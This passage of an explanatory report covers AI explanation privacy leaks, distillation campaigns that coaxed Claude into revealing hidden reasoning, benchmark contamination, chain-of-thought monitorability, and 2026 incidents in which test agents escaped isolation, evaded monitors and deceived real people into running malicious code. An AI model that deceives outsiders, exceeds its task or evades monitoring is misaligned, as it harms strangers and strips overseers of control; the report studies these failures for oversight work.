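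Milli and colleagues found that blurring a model's explanations made practically no difference to copying. They used SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to an input several times and averages the gradients. In the readmission example it could not make any difference, because all the gradients being averaged are the same. The researchers had chosen the settings that gave the clearest explanations, so heavier blurring might protect a model better, but the patient would also learn less.

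Explanations can also expose the people in the training data. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) studies membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a person's record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. If the model was trained only on patients of an HIV clinic, confirming that a person's record was used reveals a diagnosis. In the paper's tests, half of the records came from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

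Their attack measures how unevenly an explanation spreads influence over the features of a record. For an explanation with values φ₁ to φₙ and mean μ, it calculates

variance = (φ₁ − μ)² + … + (φₙ − μ)²

and guesses that the record was in the training data if the variance is below a threshold. For example, an explanation of (0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2) has a variance of 0.01, and one of (3, −2, 4, −1) has a variance of 26. With a threshold of 1, the attacker would guess that the developer had trained on the first record but not the second. This works because training pushes the boundary between the model's categories away from the training examples. Records near the boundary, where small changes matter a lot, are more often ones the model has not seen.

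Shokri and colleagues found that gradient explanations leaked a significant amount of information about individual records, though how much depended on the data. In their experiments on artificial data, the variance of the explanations revealed nothing when records had few features, revealed more as features were added, and revealed less again once there were so many features that the model failed to learn.

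SmoothGrad resisted this attack better, although it had hardly hindered the copying. This is probably because copying requires only the general slope of the model, which survives averaging, while membership inference depends on fine detail around one record. Shokri and colleagues attribute the resistance to the artificial inputs such methods use. These inputs are unlike real data and can make an explanation less faithful to the model, so a patient who gains privacy may receive a wrong account of the decision.

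Some systems explain a decision by showing the training records that influenced it most. This leaks far more, and Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost the whole training set when the data had many features. Unusual records tend to have the most influence, so members of minorities were at particular risk. *DeepLeak* (2026) lists later attacks that reconstruct faces or infer a person's race from explanations. It also describes defences based on differential privacy, which adds enough random noise that no single record can noticeably change the result. Adding more noise improves privacy but makes the explanation less accurate.

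A developer may withhold explanations to protect patients or to protect its product, and the two reasons deserve different treatment. Patients did not agree to have their records exposed, so a hospital has good reason to show example-based explanations only to staff who may already see those records. Keeping the formula of a readmission score secret is harder to defend, since doctors could find mistakes in it if they saw it. Milli and colleagues note that secrecy can also serve the public, because people can game a model they know. This is a reason to keep a fraud detector secret, but it hardly applies to a kidney test.

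### Reasoning text and distillation

Carlini and colleagues ask whether stealing part of a model is any more dangerous than distillation. To distill a model, a company sends it many questions and trains another model to produce similar replies, so that the second model acquires some of the first's abilities. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

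Reasoning text is better material for training a copy of a model than answers alone. If the model answers a question about a child's dose of a medicine with only "5 mg", the copy can learn that one dose. It can learn a method that works for other children if the output also includes the steps: find the child's weight, look up the dose per kilogram, multiply the two and check the result against the maximum dose.

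Cadena 3's *Informe de Anthropic revela ataques de destilación por parte de empresas chinas* reports that Anthropic normally shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. People trying to copy Claude have found ways around this. One posed as a translation client and asked Claude to put its earlier working memory into Japanese. In another campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, every request included the same instruction, which made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer.

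Almost all the figures on distillation come from the companies that say they are its victims. OpenAI began raising concerns about the Chinese developer DeepSeek soon after DeepSeek released R1 in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*. OpenAI repeated the accusation in a memo to Congress in February 2026. In September it accused another Chinese developer, Moonshot, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* notes that OpenAI had given much less detail than Anthropic.

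Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claimed in February that three Chinese companies had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) lists 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. In September Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot, both between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

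These numbers do not show how fast distillation grew, because the periods and companies differ and Anthropic may have become better at detecting it. Alibaba's alleged campaign illustrates why detection is hard. It used more than 3,500 accounts, so if all were active for the whole three months, each sent fewer than 500 requests a day on average, which a busy legitimate company could easily match. Anthropic linked the accounts through the instruction they shared.

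The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much the copies improved. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but Anthropic could not quantify them precisely. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it published the claims.

American agencies have made stronger accusations. The advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. Its dates are unreliable, because it says DeepSeek copied GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse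 Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much China's AI sector as a whole depends on distillation.

### Protecting the public or protecting a business

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that distillation endangers the public because a copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Training on a model's useful answers passes on its abilities, but the copy will refuse harmful requests only if the copier trains it to. The argument is strongest for dangerous skills. Infobae reports Anthropic's claim that Z.ai tried to extract cyber abilities from Claude Fable, found its defences too hard to defeat, and turned to an older, less advanced model. If that is true, the defences kept a dangerous ability from spreading, at least for a while.

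Most of the copying the companies describe has a more ordinary purpose. Anthropic says the February campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and using software tools. The government advisory also lists legal work, creative writing and customer service. A copied customer-service model competes with the original but is little help to someone who wants to build a weapon. Coding skill is harder to classify because it also helps with cyberattacks.

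The accusers have commercial and political interests in the outcome. American developers charge for services that compete with Chinese models people can use without a subscription. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently supported export restrictions to slow China's AI progress. A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. Its first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative to China's open-weight models, which is more industrial policy than safety policy.

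The accusers may be right even though they have an interest in the matter, and some of the alleged conduct would harm the public whatever one thinks of trade secrets. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's replies as its own, so those customers did not know which company was receiving their questions.

Hiding reasoning text makes it harder for every honest user to catch a model's errors. Suppose an assistant calculating a child's dose for a nurse misreads the child's weight as 52 kg instead of 25 kg. The full text would probably show the wrong weight, but a summary might say only that the dose was "adjusted for weight", and the nurse would miss an error she could have caught in seconds. Researchers also need the full text to study whether it gives overseers reliable evidence, so if it is hidden, they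 can do this work only if the developer grants them special access. Less is lost if the text does not reflect how the model reached its answer, but outsiders need the full text to find that out too.

If developers hid reasoning text only to protect the public, they could show it to a verified hospital asking about children's doses and hide it from anonymous accounts or on questions about cyberattacks. Hiding it from every customer on every subject is more consistent with protecting a business. Developers could correctly reply that copiers use false identities and that reasoning text about doses still teaches a copier's model general reasoning. But competitors want to sell general reasoning too, so keeping it from copiers also protects the business.

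Other countermeasures also affect honest users. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* reports that Anthropic now requires stronger verification for educational, research and startup accounts, which may slow the outsiders most likely to study the model. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) doubts that such efforts can stop distillation.

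The agencies' advice to developers is riskier. They recommend that developers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the copy learns less. Suppose 100 of a developer's 100,000 accounts belong to copiers, and its detector catches 95 of them but also flags 1% of honest accounts. It would flag 999 honest accounts, or 91% of all the accounts it flagged. If the hospital's account were among them, its nurses could receive deliberately altered answers about doses with no sign that anything was wrong. Suspending the account would be much safer for patients, although it would also alert a real copier, who could then open a new one.

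## How openness affects the reliability of safety tests

A developer that altered its model's answers to suspected copiers would also mislead any outside tester whose account it flagged by mistake. Even without such interference, a safety test can become unreliable because its questions are public. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, so a published test can end up in the training data of the models it is later used to assess. A developer can also train a model for the test on purpose. In both cases, the score no longer shows how the model behaves on cases it has not seen.

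### How a published test loses its value

Suppose researchers publish a set of harmful requests. A model refuses 80% of harmful requests it has never seen, but 99% of those that were in its training data. If half of the test has leaked, the model scores

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 99% = 89.5%

The model lets through about one in ten harmful requests on the test, but one in five of the requests written by people who misuse it. A rival model that never trained on the test and refuses 88% of unseen requests would be safer but rank lower.

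Readers cannot correct the score unless they know how much of the test leaked. No company in the 2025 transparency index disclosed this. A score of 89.5% could come from a model that saw none of the test and refuses 89.5% of all requests, or from a model that saw four-fifths of the test and refuses only 51.5% of new requests.

Removing a test from the training data is difficult. According to *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take shortcuts, a search for exact copies misses paraphrased questions, and a model can learn a test from other datasets derived from it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, concludes that no single method detects every kind of contamination. A developer that reports "no contamination detected" should therefore say how it searched and what data it could search.

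*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) argues that the problem has recently become worse. It cites audits in which an agent, in 23% of its attempts, stated hidden test requirements that nobody had given it, whereas its predecessor never did. The agent kept following those requirements after the auditors changed the task to contradict them. In the paper's own experiment, four public base models (models that have had only their initial training) received a few examples from each of 20 tests. Some of the models then wrote out other questions from the same test, including the options and answers.

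The paper proposes an "Anti-Hack" score, which counts every leaked question as wrong. In the example above, the model would score 40%, because it correctly refuses 80% of the clean half and gets no credit for the rest. That score is too low, since the model would have refused most of the leaked questions even without the leak. The 80% score on the clean half better predicts how the model will handle new requests, provided the leaked questions were not unusually easy or hard. Both methods require finding the leaked questions first.

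### Why researchers publish tests anyway

Outsiders cannot repeat a secret test, and they may not notice if it measures the wrong thing. For example, many jailbreak tests count an attack as successful whenever the model fails to refuse. StrongREJECT, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), criticizes this because a model may comply but give useless instructions. Outsiders can check for that only if they can read the responses. Another benchmark, JailbreakBench, requires people who submit attacks to make them public.

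However, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that most public benchmarks stay useful for almost no time. It adds that developers can tune a model to score well with a published automated judge as well as to pass published prompts. Some researchers generate new prompts for each round of testing so that memorised answers don't help, but then two models may not get exactly the same test.

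### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard tests for AI, released its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. The benchmark measures how much a model's safeguards weaken when someone tries to get around them. Maple and colleagues began with 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards such as violent crime, privacy and weapons of mass harm. They sent each request to eight open-weight models as it was, then sent it again in versions altered by known jailbreak techniques. The difference is the Resilience Gap:

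Resilience Gap = share of safe responses without an attack − share of safe responses under attack

Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smallest models. If the overall average gives every model equal weight, the average gap for the five larger models was close to zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe responses under attack.

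Maple and colleagues don't treat those three results as proof of robustness. The models may have failed to understand the altered requests, or the automated judge may have made mistakes. A developer may also have trained a model to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside it is harmless. Training for the test in this way would make the model less useful without making it better at recognising harm.

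The benchmark's disclosure policy divides the material as follows:

| | Public | Available only to authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Each model's overall grade and Resilience Gap; results by hazard and by type of attack, pooled across all models | Each model's results for each hazard and type of attack |
| Attacks | The classification of attacks | The attacks chosen, exact prompts, templates and code |
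| Scoring | The rubric, the rules for a violation and the judge's measured error rates | The models used as judges, their prompts and their decision thresholds |

Maple and colleagues give two reasons for withholding the attacks: people could misuse them, and developers could train on them. The second reason is stronger here because the benchmark uses only existing techniques, many from published research, which a determined attacker can find elsewhere. A tested collection would still save that attacker work, especially against open-weight models, which nobody can fix centrally.

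Maple and colleagues judged each disclosure by the worst harm it could realistically cause, rather than the typical harm, because a published result cannot be taken back. For weapons of mass harm, they do not expect to ever publish anything more detailed than results pooled across models. For child sexual exploitation, they expect to publish results for individual models later, but only with margins of error, after child-safety experts told them that such results would help organisations that respond to this abuse.

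That condition is sensible, because 24 requests per hazard are too few to measure one model's safety precisely. If a model responds unsafely to 20% of them, the margin of error from sampling alone is about 16 percentage points either way. The automated judge adds more errors, and tended to mark safe responses as unsafe. Maple and colleagues left one of their twelve attacks out of the results because the judge could not assess it properly. For now, a hospital can learn which of the eight models resists jailbreaks best overall, but not which is weakest on self-harm.

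### Private test sets

Some benchmarks keep only part of the test secret. AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark that the jailbreak test builds on, has more than 24,000 prompts in each language it supports, split between a public practice set and a private official set. Developers and researchers can study the practice prompts to see what the test is like, but the official grade comes from prompts that developers should not have seen.

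Readers then have to trust whoever holds the private set, because they cannot see whether its prompts are fair, whether the judge's scores are correct, or whether a developer obtained a copy. MLCommons keeps the evidence for authorised auditors and researchers, but the only review it reports so far is by one of its own member organisations, which looked at how the attacks were implemented. Employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which develop AI models themselves, also co-authored the benchmark. A review by someone with no stake in the results would make them much more credible, though none of this suggests that they are wrong.

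The holder of a private test set can provide some assurance without revealing the prompts. It could publish a hash of the test set before testing begins, as Anthropic does with its unpublished flaw reports, and release the prompts when it retires the test. Anyone could then confirm that every model was tested on the same prompts. The hash would not show that the prompts were well chosen, and this check would come too late for customers who had already relied on the score.

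Private prompts also become less private when testers send them to a hosted model, because the prompts pass through the developer's servers and the developer could store them. Testers can avoid this with an open-weight model by running it on their own machines.

Scores also reveal information, even if the prompts never leak. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each of which refuses 80% of harmful requests, to a private test of 264 prompts. If the scores vary independently by chance, the highest score will average between 84% and 85%. The developer can release the version with that score and report it truthfully, although that version is no safer than the other 19. Limiting the number of submissions, or testing the chosen version again on fresh prompts, would largely prevent this.

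### Reasoning text as evidence

Training can also make a model's reasoning text less reliable as evidence. An overseer who reads "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" learns that a prompt injection has worked. But if the developer trains the model to write acceptable-looking reasoning, the overseer learns less from reading it.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's written reasoning is informative. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AISI contributed to the paper. Nearly all leading language models use a design called the transformer, which passes each token through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many steps of a calculation the model can do before it writes something down. For a longer calculation, it has to write intermediate results and read them back, much as a person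 uses paper for long division. So on hard tasks, some of the real reasoning has to appear in the text. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even though they don't need to, and further training could change this habit.

The usual training method also helps, because developers reward a reasoning model mainly for correct final answers and do not grade the reasoning text before them. That text can therefore reveal things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat.

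Korbak and colleagues describe several kinds of training that could weaken this evidence. The most direct is to reward the reasoning itself for being short, polite or inoffensive. A developer can avoid this by hiding the reasoning from the automated graders that score answers during training, but training can still affect the reasoning indirectly. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good may change the reasoning too. If human raters see the reasoning, it may also influence their ratings, which a grader later learns from. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) found that even harmless-looking training on writing style can make reasoning text less informative.

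This creates a problem for transparency, because showing the text to users may make it a less faithful record of the model's reasoning. Suppose the hospital assistant's reasoning text considers a dangerously high dose before rejecting it. A nurse who sees this may complain, and the developer may train the model to leave such thoughts out. The nurse would then see more reassuring text, but investigators would lose a record of what the model had considered. Because of this risk, Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation for or against showing reasoning text to users. They do recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards and consider them when deciding whether to release a model.

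They do not want developers to protect reasoning text at any cost, since training the reasoning directly might make a model safer. They also warn that clean reasoning text is not strong evidence of safety, because a model may do the important part of its reasoning without writing it down. Some dangerous actions may also need little reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) finds that reasoning text can leave out what influenced an answer even on tasks the model cannot do without writing out its reasoning. That study covers only harmless behaviour, so it is not clear how often the same would happen with dangerous behaviour.

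### OpenAI's statement about GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its reasoning text and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra evaded its monitors in some of the tests where OpenAI told it to.

OpenAI measures how often a model follows instructions about the wording or style of its reasoning text, and the highest reported score has risen quickly. OpenAI prefers a low score because text that a model can easily control is weaker evidence. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that none of the 13 models in a March 2026 study scored above about 15.4%. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra scored 60.9% on reasoning of medium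 length, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. The March scores may be for reasoning of a different length, but Astra also scored far higher than Sol on the same test.

In mitigation, OpenAI said that the worrying results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking text. It also reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. It extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use where the model operates software tools. OpenAI said that developers also need ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning, which Financial Express reports may include monitoring the model's internal activity.

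The claim that Astra behaves better than Sol is harder to assess because Astra is also harder to monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is good evidence of better behaviour only if the monitor catches about the same share of each model's misbehaviour. If it caught 90% of Sol's and only 45% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if the two models behaved equally badly. Nothing suggests that detection fell that far, and OpenAI's other tests also favour Astra.

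Press reports linked the decline to Astra's design, which reportedly passes information through the same layers several times and so allows more reasoning before the model writes anything. If the reports are right, the design weakens the argument that hard tasks force a model to write its reasoning down. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Olson argues in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma* that competition pushes companies toward such designs because the models can be cheaper and more powerful.

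Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report monitorability. OpenAI reported it and released the model anyway. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI have since concluded in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they become more capable.

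### AISI's findings of December 2026

Evidence from outside the companies supports this. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 25 experts to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change, and AISI began tracking the properties that oversight depends on. On 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

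The figures that follow come from a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models that AISI tested managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at following instructions to leave particular content out of their reasoning, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

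Another experiment tested whether a monitor that sees only a model's actions would detect the model escaping a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The rate was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for an unnamed newer model that AISI calls DERWENT.

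These percentages leave out runs in which the model refused to try, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs (0.36 × 0.45). If earlier models refused less often, the increase across all runs was smaller than the threefold rise in these percentages. The 45% figure is still more useful for judging the monitor, because the monitor is meant to catch models that have already started to act. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions.

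The result also means that developers cannot count on records of actions to make up for less informative reasoning text. OpenAI has said that monitoring reasoning text would probably have caught its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, if it had been running. The same monitoring would protect less well against a model whose reasoning text was less informative.

Safety tests are also less reliable when models suspect they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how safely it behaves in real use, such as in a hospital. Reasoning text is one of the few ways to notice this suspicion, so if the text becomes less informative, researchers could lose the warning while the problem remains. AISI still considers monitoring useful,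 especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

### Publishing monitorability

Outsiders can follow this decline only if developers report it in a comparable way. Davies and Bearman propose five indicators:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the full reasoning text and the relevant details of the model's design
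- how easily a person can read the text
- how well it matches the model's actual reasoning
- how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor
- how much the text adds to what the monitor could learn from actions alone

They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each disclosed some of these five, but not all. Google DeepMind, for example, called its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though still legible. Most of the disclosures are based on the companies' private tests, which outsiders cannot repeat without the reasoning text.

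If companies gave the full text to qualified researchers rather than to every user, the researchers could check the companies' results. This would also avoid most of the pressure that worries Korbak and colleagues, since researchers are less likely than customers to complain about an alarming sentence. It would keep the text away from rivals who want to copy the model, too.

Developers could train for a published monitorability score as they can for any other test. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* acknowledges that a model could get a perfect score on its measure by naming every factor as influential, in which case an overseer would learn nothing. Davies and Bearman let developers choose their own tests for each indicator, partly to make such gaming harder. This makes it harder for readers to compare one developer's score with another's.

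## Where safety testing and safeguards conflict with security

Even a test that no model has seen before will mislead if it is too unlike real use. To find out how much damage an attacker could do with a model, testers give it what an attacker would, such as hacking tools, plenty of time and an internet connection. They also switch off its safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have helped. This creates the hazard that the testers want to measure, and they have to contain it until the test ends.

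Suppose testers want to know whether an AI agent could break into a hospital's network and change patients' doses. They can build a copy of the network with invented patients, so that nobody is harmed if the agent succeeds. But if they connect the copy to the internet, the agent may also reach a real hospital's network.

### AISI's incident of July 2026

Britain's AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models while comparing two simulated networks. According to its *Incident Report*, published in August, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

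| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project by deceiving the project's maintainer, who refused to accept it. The agent also tried to persuade other people to run harmful code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

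Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, but these rates are poor estimates of how often either model would do so elsewhere. Most of the actions beyond the task came from one agent's sustained effort. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not complete the task within the rules. That mistake explains only part of the behaviour, since an agent also went beyond its task in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

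The evidence suggests the incident was not a publicity stunt to show off the developers' products, though the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected one. AISI is a government body, and in its report it blames its own set-up as well as the models. GitHub, which hosts the project, also confirmed that some of the actions broke its rules.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that the incident showed why such testing matters. He has a point, because AISI learned that these models would deceive strangers to complete a task, which a test without internet access might never have revealed. But AISI goes too far in calling this a "controlled evaluation", because the maintainer had not agreed to take part and stopped the agent's actions before AISI knew about them.

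### AISI's changes to its tests

AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. But the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, so it went unnoticed for up to three days. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that it had made three changes and could resume most of its testing:

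- It controls internet access more tightly. Testers now have to justify giving an agent access, which used to be the default in cyber tests.
- It monitors tests as they run, so that it can flag or block an action that goes beyond the task.
- It has reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. It had promised to check that agents can solve each task by the intended route, and to limit in advance what an agent can do if it exceeds its instructions.

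AISI had also never told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. A later experiment suggests that a warning would not have been enough. The Indian Express reports that AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of the model's work so far and let it continue. AISI repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often. Sometimes it acknowledged that the attack would be harmful and then went ahead. When it misjudged its targets, it always mistook real ones for simulated ones.

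The model may have suspected that this experiment was itself a test, and telling a model that a target is real is different from forbidding it to attack. Even so, the result is a good reason to rely more on network controls than on instructions. Blocking connections to outside websites works whatever reasons the agent gives, whereas an AI monitor may miss behaviour that the agent's reasoning makes look justified. Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed it because the model's faulty reasoning had this effect.

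### What safer tests miss

Later in 2026, AISI tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took it five months to build. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI ran every test without internet access. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI still switched off the models' cyber safeguards but monitored their actions separately to keep them within the test.

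GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

Offline tests are least informative about models that fail them, because a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes. Both Astra models succeeded without the internet, so it is hard to argue that AISI needed a riskier test to show that they were dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is harder to interpret, because with internet access the model might have looked up the information it lacked, downloaded a better tool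 or tricked an employee into helping.

Testers can recover some of this realism without endangering anyone. They can store copies of useful websites and tools inside the closed network, and have staff or other AI models play the company's employees. This takes more work, and a model may detect that the employees are not real and behave differently.

Zero Energy was unrealistic in other ways that had little to do with protecting outsiders. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports that the network had no security team to respond to attacks, no real users and no cloud services, and that a standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. Most of these omissions made the attack easier. AISI could add a security team to a closed network without putting outsiders at any new risk, so safety does not justify leaving one out.

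AISI also made a configuration error that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. Because the network was closed, this error only made the result less informative about whether a model could break in from outside, whereas the errors in July contributed to attacks on strangers.

### The Hugging Face breach

Cutting agents off from the internet protects outsiders only if the agents cannot get back online. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of several models with reduced safeguards and had tried to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around the controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. METR, which evaluates AI models, later counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, about 700 of which joined the attack.

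Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also gained access to systems or accounts belonging to customers of other companies. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided to let the test continue. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Live monitoring is therefore useful only if someone has the authority to stop a test and is willing to do so. A staff member who halts an expensive run over a false alarm faces immediate consequences, while the harm from letting it continue may fall on strangers.

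OpenAI considered the breach as much an alignment failure as a security failure, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article. Better isolation would have kept the agents inside, but they would still have been willing to attack outsiders. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had imposed a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

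After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cyber test runs and found three cases in which models had gained access to real organisations' systems. It attributed these cases to misconfigured test environments and paused those tests. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* adds that two of the organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them. In a separate test that the company Irregular ran for OpenAI, the target's invented name happened to match a real website. The model had been told that it had no internet access, so it treated the real site as part of the exercise and attacked it.

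### Refusals that block defenders

Testing a model with its safeguards off is dangerous, but the safeguards also make it less useful to people who protect computer systems. A hospital technician who suspects a weakness in the patient records system may ask a model to find it and show that it is real, because the supplier will want proof. An attacker who wants to steal the records may make the same request in the same words, so a model that refuses it hinders both the technician and the attacker.

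A refusal can block valuable security work. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that staff in two British government pilots used advanced AI to identify more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. The partners in Project Glasswing found many more.

Evaluating a safeguard requires knowing what share of requests it refuses from attackers and what share it refuses from defenders. A developer that reports only the share for attackers leaves out the defensive work the safeguard blocks. Suppose 990 defenders and 10 attackers ask a model for help with security work. If the safeguard refuses 90% of the attackers and 30% of the defenders, it turns away 9 attackers and 297 defenders. It then reduces harm only if the average attacker would do more than 33 times as much damage as the average defender would prevent. A ratio that high is plausible for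 help with shutting down a hospital's network, but much less so for help with checking a few lines of code.

A chemistry benchmark suggests that current models weigh these risks poorly. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, developed it with a US government centre and tried it on about 30 models. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question had high risk and little benefit, but they did not. Models answered most questions even when they identified the potential for misuse.

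DualChem covers chemistry, so it does not show how often models wrongly refuse a technician. But if refusals in cybersecurity match risk as poorly as they do in chemistry, developers could make them more accurate and so both help defenders and hinder attackers. The two aims would conflict only for requests whose wording does not reveal their purpose, such as the technician's.

### Access by verified identity

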